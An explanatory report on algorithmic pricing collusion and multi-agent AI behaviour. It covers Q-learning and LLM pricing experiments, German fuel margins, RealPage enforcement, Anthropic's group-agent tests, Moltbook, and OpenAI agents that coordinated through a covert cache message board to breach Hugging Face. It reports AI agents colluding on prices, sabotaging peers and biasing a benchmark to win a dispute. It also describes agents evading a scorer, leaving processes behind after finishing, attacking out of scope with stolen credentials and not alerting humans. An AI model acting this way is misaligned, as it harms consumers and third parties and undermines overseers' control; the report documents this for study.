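For example, suppose a program estimates that undercutting a rival who charges $1.92 is worth 650. It undercuts and earns $41, but the rival cuts its own price, and the program's highest estimate in the new situation is only 550. With δ = 0.95 and α = 0.15, the new estimate for undercutting is 0.85 × 650 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 550) ≈ 637. Staying at $1.92 forever is worth 33.80 / (1 − 0.95) = 676. After this happens enough times, the program stops undercutting.

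In the main experiment, two such programs competed in the market described above. Each chose among 15 prices based only on the two prices from the previous period, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the one with the highest estimate. A session normally ended when, for both programs, the price with the highest estimate in each situation had not changed for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment.

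They measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The monopoly profit is what each firm earns at the price that maximizes their joint profit. The index is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It was 0.85 in the main experiment, equivalent to about $32 a period in the table, and stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning settings. The coarse set of prices explains only a little of this increase above 0, since choosing the nearest available price above the competitive one would give an index of about 0.12.

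Programs that had failed to learn could also charge high prices. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both had settled at $1.78, the other program then dropped its price to about $1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The punishment made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both programs went even lower in the next period. This is consistent with a price war and hard to explain as a mechanical return to the old price.

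The programs also priced fairly competitively when punishment couldn't work. Without memory of past prices, they earned only slightly more than the coarse price list would explain. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that future losses hardly mattered, the index fell to 0.16. This is strong evidence that the high prices depended on the threat of punishment.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority, so researchers can reconstruct their prices in detail. The records don't show which stations use pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They classed a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these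 three measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017, when the software became widely available.

Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station with a better manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had. A decision at Shell's headquarters makes adoption more likely at all its stations but shouldn't depend on who manages one of them.

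On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 9% on average. Stations with no competitor in their postcode had no measurable gain, although they should have gained too if the software had merely predicted demand better. In postcodes with two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, about 38%, when both did. Prices there rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds 2 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

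The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, Assad and colleagues estimated the increase in two-station markets at 28%. In the version published in 2024, they report the same pattern in those markets and also in markets with three stations.

The explanation is also open to dispute. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If two neighbouring stations had the same supplier, the software's design could have kept their prices high even if neither program learned anything. But margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, which fits gradual learning better than a feature present from the start. Stations in these markets had also become more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, so a station gained less by undercutting.

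### Language models in the same market

Unlike a Q-learning program, which has to learn each market from scratch, a language model has already been trained on text about price wars. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, an agent received its costs, a price ceiling, the last 100 periods of market history and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was a program.

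Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. In one, they told the agent not to undermine profitability; in the other, they told it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Most shop owners would probably regard both versions as harmless. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to the joint maximum. The second led to an average profit of $28.62, which gives a profit-gain index of about 0.55.

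In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average profit was $27.19, so the index is

(27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) ≈ 0.43.

The tendency therefore persisted in a model released two years after the original experiment, though it was weaker than GPT-4's with the same instructions.

To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes. The agent's next price was on average about 4 cents higher than in the original run after a note in favor of avoiding a price war, and about 4 cents lower after a note in favor of undercutting. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the two notes had opposite effects.

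The evidence that these agents punish undercutting is weaker. Under the first version of the instructions, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its price by only about 1 cent on average in the next period. If that response holds for large cuts, and seller A drops from $1.92 to $1.66 and stays there, seller B's price would settle at around $1.87. A would then earn about $39 a period, more than the $33.80 it gave up. So the agents may have avoided a price war that wouldn't have been very severe. One of the paper's tests supports this, because when agents with different instructions competed, the one with the undercutting hint charged less and earned more.

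Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if a system of rewards and punishments supports them. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any prices above the competitive level that learning programs produce without human design. Customers pay the higher price either way. But if undercutting is profitable, a firm that notices can change the instructions it gives its program, and the high prices may not last.

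Agents that can talk to each other can agree on prices directly instead of relying on hints in the prices they set. In a Bertrand game that Anthropic described in August 2026, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10 at wholesale, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

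When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence of it, because sellers with the same costs and similar products would also charge the same price under fierce competition. The more important measure is how far the price was above 10, but Anthropic doesn't report this or the number of runs. The agreed price floors are much clearer evidence of collusion.

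Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms came to specialise in different goods, again without communicating.

### How far the simulations apply

Calvano and colleagues' programs learn too slowly for most real markets. With one set of learning rates, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. At one price change every five minutes, that is about eight years, during which costs, products and competitors would all change. However, profits start to rise well before the programs settle, and firms could do some of the training in simulations. The objection largely doesn't apply to language models, which reached high prices within 300 periods.

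Another objection is that the competing programs were too similar. Two copies of the same program may coordinate easily because they respond to the same situation in the same way. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit-gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of the coordination was specific to the original pair. The index then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Fish and colleagues found prices above the competitive level even when the two agents had different instructions, though both ran on GPT-4. They have since found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. Real competitors may well use different models, but those models may have learned from much the same writing about price wars.

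The simulated markets are also simple. Collusion weakened as Calvano and colleagues made theirs more realistic, but it didn't disappear:

| Change to the market | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Moderate random changes in demand | 0.80 |
| Larger random changes in demand | 0.70 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Competitor that enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |

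They made these changes one at a time, but a real market has most of them at once. A related study, *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, found that Q-learning programs could also collude when they could monitor one another only imperfectly. Falls in demand then set off price wars, as cheating did, because the programs couldn't tell the two apart. The petrol study is the best reply to the objection that the changes were tested separately, because it covers a real market with thousands of stations, though the researchers had to infer what the software was doing.

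### What the law can reach

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two petrol station owners who agree on a price over the phone break this law, but they generally don't if each watches the other's sign and decides not to undercut it, even if drivers pay the same. Courts and regulators have tolerated this tacit collusion partly because people rarely manage to collude without talking, and partly because it is hard to design a remedy when a judge can't sensibly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices.

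Pricing programs weaken the first of these reasons. Two merchants with no wish to collude could each ask a language model to maximise profit and end up charging collusive prices. An investigator would find no phone call or message. The agents in Anthropic's private channel would at least have left a written agreement, although someone would still have to decide whether an agreement between two agents counts as one between their owners.

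The best-known US case avoids this problem because it involves a shared supplier. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued the company in 2024, alleging that landlords gave it confidential data and that its software used the data to align their rents. Lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. In such cases, prosecutors can look for an agreement in the contracts and the exchange of data.

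RealPage settled in November 2025. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms:

- The software may no longer use competitors' non-public data when it sets a rent.
- RealPage may train its models only on non-public data that is at least 12 months old, and not on active leases.
- The models may not calculate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
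- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned rents between competitors.

The company pays no damages, according to Rico (2025). It says its use of the data has lowered rents, and it expects the settlement to "bless" the legality of its products, The Real Deal (2025) reports.

Most of the enforcement in 2026 has come from the same case. A federal judge in North Carolina approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar on 2 March (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). The court approved RealPage's own settlement in May, though MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the approval as final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. By 1 July the judge had also issued a final judgment against another landlord, LivCor. These orders bind only the companies that signed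 them. A separate class action against RealPage and many landlords led to its own settlements.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Companies may not use or distribute one as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. The law is broader than the RealPage settlement because it isn't limited to confidential data. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

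Neither the settlement nor the Californian law clearly covers two sellers who use separate programs and only public prices, as the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations do, and possibly many of the German petrol stations. Two shops that send their competitors' prices to the same commercial language model might be using a common pricing algorithm under the Californian law, but a claimant would still need to show an agreement or coercion.

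US prosecutors have nevertheless warned companies not to blame the software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who told an antitrust conference in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Unlike those who pursue human cartels, investigators of pricing algorithms can demand a copy of the program, run it in a simulated market, force a price cut and see how it responds, as Calvano and colleagues point out. With a language model, they would also need the exact instructions, the agent's notes and the same version of the model, because changing one sentence can alter the prices. They would have to repeat the test many times, since the model's answers vary. A firm could run the same test before it lets an agent set prices. Asking the model whether it would collude is no substitute for this test. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running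 GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't.

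## How groups of agents behave: Anthropic's experiments and Moltbook

A test of one agent may reveal little about how a group will behave. In August 2026, alongside the vulnerability search and the pricing game, Anthropic described experiments in which groups of its models had to build software together, share information and deal with contradictory orders. Moltbook, a public social network for agents that opened in January 2026, shows what agents do outside experiments. Anthropic's groups often failed because their members behaved too much alike, while most agents on Moltbook hardly interacted.

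### Building a game together

Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to write a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared code repository. Agents changed the shared code by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect once merged into the main version. Some groups formed their own teams, some received a list of team types, and some had an agent acting as chief executive.

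After 12 hours, the games were bad under all three arrangements, with confusing interfaces and hard-to-learn rules. The models differed much more in how they handled one another's code. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those on Opus 4.6 opened 980. They merged only a small share, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. With both models, the merged share fell steeply as the groups grew.

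Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because the agents stayed out of one another's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. Suppose an agent writes 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another. Other agents wrote 10% of the first file and 90% of the second. Weighting these shares by the agent's own part in each file gives

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

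An agent that works entirely alone scores 0, and one that mostly makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1. Only Sonnet 5 combined a fairly high score with a high merge rate. An operator who looked only at the merge rate could therefore mistake agents working separately for a well-coordinated team.

### Why copies make the same mistake

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same moment. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems.

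This can happen without any agent imitating another. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Copies of the model given the same input assign the same probabilities, so their answers differ only because of random sampling. If a model gives a certain name a probability of 60%, about 18 of 30 copies will choose it.

This similarity makes it more likely that many agents will make the same mistake at once, even when the average number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making a particular mistake, so three make it on average. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that more than half make it at once is less than one in 100 million. If all the agents always act alike, that chance is 10%. Real copies fall between these extremes, so asking one copy to check another gives less protection than asking an independent reviewer.

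In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Frequent requests might well have helped a single agent, but they blocked the system when every agent sent them. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, though it expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

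### Whom to believe

Anthropic also tested whether agents could tell which sources to trust. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. When lies were more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

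A second test, called a hidden profile, required agents to trust a colleague who disagreed with the rest. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Anna and Ben. All four know the same three facts in Anna's favour, and each also knows a different fact in Ben's favour. If the facts matter equally, Ben is the better candidate by four facts to three, but each agent initially sees a three-to-one case for Anna. The group can find the right answer only if its members share their private facts and take one another's seriously.

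In 400 trials per model, a majority of the Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on the other models. If four agents voted by tossing coins, at least three would choose the better option 31% of the time (5/16), so discussion gave most of these groups little or no advantage over chance. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. When the facts fit into one agent's context, it is probably better to collect them there than to have several agents discuss them.

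Making the agents more sceptical would help against a lying scout but hurt when only one colleague has the decisive fact. People handle this partly through institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. The agents in these tests had no comparable way to judge one another.

### Three agents with contradictory orders

Anthropic based its conflict experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It ordered three copies of the same model to convert one shared Python program, each into a different language. The agents didn't know about one another at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

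The agents quickly concluded that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They sabotaged one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguised their own activity. Mythos 5 ended 98% of its episodes with a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. In some other runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

The 98% figure measures only the final outcome. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent first won by force and later undid what it had done. Anthropic found that its most capable models could take forceful action faster, so they did not behave better in every respect.

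In many of the successful episodes, across the models, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to intervene. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, they settled the dispute themselves with a contest to see which language ran the program fastest. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned their users' orders. A truce can leave two users with something they didn't ask for, under an agreement they never saw. The orders were contradictory from the start, so it would have been better for the agents to message the users before starting work.

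### Agreement without instruction

Agents can also become more alike by following one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave groups of agents a choice between two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. Half the agents started with each option. One agent at a time then saw a list of the others' choices and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. The study later appeared in *Science Advances*, and *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) was among the reports on it.

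For almost all the models, the chance of choosing k closely followed

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)].

Here m is the share choosing k minus the share choosing z, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of a group has chosen k, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses k with a probability of 55%, which is less than 60%, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 3, the probability is 77%, so the majority tends to grow. In general, a majority tends to shrink when β is below 1 and can grow when β is above 1.

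Complete agreement needs a larger β, because a big group has more members who might break ranks. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent chooses the minority option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents then produces about N × e^(−2β) dissenters per round, which is less than one when

β > ½ × ln N.

The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000. With most models, β also fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could practically reach agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

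The evidence at 1,000 agents is thin. In the preprint, De Marzo and colleagues timed GPT-4 Turbo's agreement at that size only once, and they based their conclusion about Claude on its measured β. The agents also had only the list of other agents' choices to go on, so they could do little except follow the majority, oppose it or pick at random. The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares the result with the 150 to 200 relationships a person is thought to be able to maintain. Maintaining relationships is much harder than choosing a letter from a list, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are better than people at reaching agreement. De Marzo told Öz that the experiment shows a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

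*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) came closer to how people develop conventions. Randomly paired agents each named a letter and earned points if their letters matched. They remembered only their last five games, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 agents still settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. A large enough minority that always used another letter could later change the convention.

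In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that a group of LLM agents can reverse its members' preferences. When the choice was between the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to converge on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi models converged on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama models on "his", although the individual models had nearly identical preferences. Testing a single agent would not have predicted any of these results.

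Following the majority does more damage when a question has a right answer. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up studies, neither yet peer-reviewed. In one, models that always judged line lengths correctly on their own began to give wrong answers after reading that other participants had done so. In the other, a few agents that persistently supported a harmful opinion could win over the rest of a group, which kept that opinion after the researchers removed those agents.

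However, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found in *Can AI Agents Agree?* that agents with no preferred value often failed to agree on a number, even when no member of the group was hostile. Larger groups did worse. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports that most of the open models tested formed smaller agreeing groups when they could message their neighbours than when they couldn't communicate.

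### Moltbook, where people and agents were hard to tell apart

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site where agents write posts and people only watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that operates an agent from its owner's computer. After the owner added Moltbook, the agent regularly downloaded a checklist from the site and followed it, such as by reading the latest posts, commenting or writing new posts. Agents appeared to debate their own consciousness, found a religion based on crustaceans and call for the end of humanity, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

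Within days, security researchers found the site's database open to the public, which let anyone post as any agent. About 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, or roughly 88 each. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how much of the activity people had directed. He used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3 even though their average is the same.

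Li reasoned that an agent on a schedule posts regularly, while one prompted by a person posts irregularly. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, he classified the 15.3% whose posting irregularity measured below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear. None of the six viral themes he traced had started with a clearly autonomous account.

The percentages are less reliable than they look, because an agent that runs on a schedule may still post at irregular times. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and, without any human involvement, has a one-in-ten chance of posting each time. Its coefficient of variation would be √(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.95, just below Li's threshold for human influence, and a change in how often it posts could push it above the threshold. Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, were also unrelated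 to posting times.

His best evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown after the security breach. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so the difference may reflect which owners were paying attention rather than who wrote the posts. Moltbook's records were public and mostly in plain English, yet nobody could reliably tell from them whether an agent had acted on its own.

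### Many comments, few conversations

The agents on Moltbook rarely held conversations, regardless of who directed them. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) collected 115,031 comments from the site's first three and a half days. He found that 93.5% of them received no reply and that 34.1% of all messages were exact copies of others.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Form Without Function*, which covered 40 days and 6.7 million comments. The first comment on a post typically arrived within a minute, but 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. The site made it hard to collect deeply nested replies, so the conversations were probably somewhat deeper than they appear in the data. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected the busiest discussions again in full, and this problem affected Holtz's data much less.

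One likely reason is that the agents had no lasting memory between visits. The checklist also strongly influenced them. When the site's operators redesigned it in March, daily posts halved. The agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became an explicit step.

Other studies found more social behaviour. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, report that agents responded to social rewards and adopted the norms of particular communities. Garcia, De Marzo and Marin (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that activity and popularity were distributed much as they are in human communities. That distribution is compatible with shallow conversation, because a few accounts can write most of the posts and attract most of the attention without anyone holding a discussion.

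Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. NDTV's *Meta Acquires AI Agent Network Moltbook That Sam Altman Once Mocked* quotes a Meta spokesperson praising the site's way of connecting agents "through an always-on directory". Such a directory can be useful even if the agents' conversations have little substance.

### From copies of one model to mixed groups

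Anthropic expects agents in the world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. This should make identical mistakes less common. Anthropic still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

Moltbook gives some support to both expectations. Its agents had thousands of owners, who could give them different personalities, but a change to one shared checklist altered activity across the site. Similarly, agents from different companies could make the same mistake if they read the same faulty tool description.

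Results from groups that share one model may not carry over to mixed groups. Flint and colleagues tested each model only with copies of itself, so their results don't show what would happen if models that converge on "her" met models that converge on "his". Group behaviour also depends on what each agent can see. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that a simple model of an average agent predicts a large group well when every agent reacts to the same information, but not when agents react mainly to their neighbours. De Marzo and colleagues showed every agent the whole group's choices, which few deployed agents will see.

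Adding people makes groups of agents even harder to predict. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of agents in groups that had to develop common ways of describing things. A small share of agents helped the people agree, and a large share led the group to adopt the agents' more abstract descriptions. With a share in between, the group had trouble agreeing at all.

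## OpenAI's agents: unsanctioned message boards and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on computer-security tasks and had intended each agent to work alone. The agents coordinated through a message board they had made, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until a week after it ended.

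METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of how the agents worked together. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. METR published the report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

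### A message board in a software cache

The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to limit what they could reach. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared cache. The cache didn't keep different users' activity apart, so agents could see what others had left there.

According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving messages in this cache since 12 May, when one in a training run couldn't get a file it needed and left a note asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own. OpenAI hadn't sanctioned this use of the cache, but the agents didn't have to break into anything, because it had given them access for installing software.

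On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the cache with a clean copy, which erased the messages. The next day it began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The test's developers estimate that they accidentally made 30–40% of the programs impossible to break into by the intended route.

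Within about 20 hours, agents were again leaving one another messages, this time in folder names. Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas, which started the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one agent wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

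### A check that didn't exist

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the program. According to METR, they could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their records and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI ran no such check, but much of what the agents did afterwards, including most of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to evade it.

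The mistake had a large effect on coordination because it gave agents with different tasks the same problem, so a solution found by one would help them all. The agents also used the word "poisoned" for any agent that had already seen its flag, because they expected the scorer to disqualify that agent. A poisoned agent therefore had less to lose from a risky experiment.

The group could learn things that no single agent could. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer works. Agents used the board to arrange to leave behind small programs that would report to the others after the agents that left them had finished. One of these programs revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer. METR saw no sign that the agents had found a general way past the scorer by 13 July, and it couldn't tell how much of their coordination helped them and how much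 distracted them.

### Assignments, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the main board opened, another agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived. The new agent had a much larger budget for further work, so PHASEONE10841 gave it its notes and unfinished projects. The new agent decided that the agents were duplicating one another's work and began assigning tasks.

This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. Its share fell from closer to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became active. Many recipients passed on part of the work. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received an assignment that originated with this coordinator.

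An orchestrator emerged among the agents without anyone appointing it, but it could not enforce its instructions, and most assignments came from elsewhere. The arrangement was closer to an open-source project with a few busy organisers than to a military hierarchy.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. A resource could have an "owner", and agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to keep others from interfering with it. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and its owner didn't respond. Another agent on the team had a spare copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked up how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

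The rules often worked less well. One agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had changed shared files despite its HOLD.

The agents picked up good ideas mainly by copying one another. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody ever wrote to it. Five hours later a different agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others adopted it. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. METR also found that one agent considered verifying a signature but acted on the message without doing so. Agents using Agora write down an agreed format before they rely on it, whereas these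 agents had only examples to imitate.

### Risks taken for the group

Some experiments could end an agent's chance of completing its own task. The coordinator assigned certain agents to recruit volunteers with little budget left for these experiments. On 9 July, one volunteer tried to force a restart of its own environment and promised to report the result, but it never did. Within ten minutes, the other agents were warning that the damage was permanent and that nobody should repeat the test.

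Agents recruiting others for experiments could be insistent. When one agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours, another asked it to honour its commitment, saying that the first agent was already poisoned and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent weighed its remaining budget against the benefit to the group and concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". METR doesn't know for certain whether it went ahead.

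Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, which weakens the case for calling this altruism, as METR does. One reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed leaving reporting programs behind set one up for itself, then deleted it minutes before submitting because the risk to its own task seemed too high. Agents commonly helped the group when they had little to lose, but there is less evidence that they would give up a good chance of success.

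### From exposed passwords to 41 servers

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful records from a similar test, and asked the board for login credentials. The next day, an agent called 38148c found and posted working credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a flaw that revealed internal files from a Hugging Face server. Another agent confirmed the result, and hundreds switched to the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board at that time took part.

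By that afternoon, an agent was running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Others specialised in different parts of the attack, and several agents assigned the work. OpenAI counts 41 affected server processes and says the agents downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one of those processes to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also used an account and a server belonging to customers of two other companies.

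METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records from private datasets | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
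| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't check these classifications in detail, but they suggest a different motive from the one OpenAI emphasises. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that most were mainly trying to understand the scorer, which makes sense because many already had their flags or thought their tasks were impossible. Protecting the answers better might therefore not have been enough to prevent the attack.

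### What the agents wrote about scope

The agents often recognised that they weren't allowed to do this. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, using an email account it had found on a server the agents had broken into. It asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. The group obeyed the veto even though it was breaking into a company's servers at the time. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed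 the email was 38148c, which had found the Hugging Face credentials.

METR searched the records for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another noted that it had no user to notify. Others reported problems to the message board, as if it were the proper authority. An approved reporting channel might have helped in some of these cases. The next section covers a Google DeepMind experiment that is relevant to this possibility.

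### Why nobody stopped them

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found some cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the cache as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' heavy use of the cache then caused the 4 July outage, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the cache.

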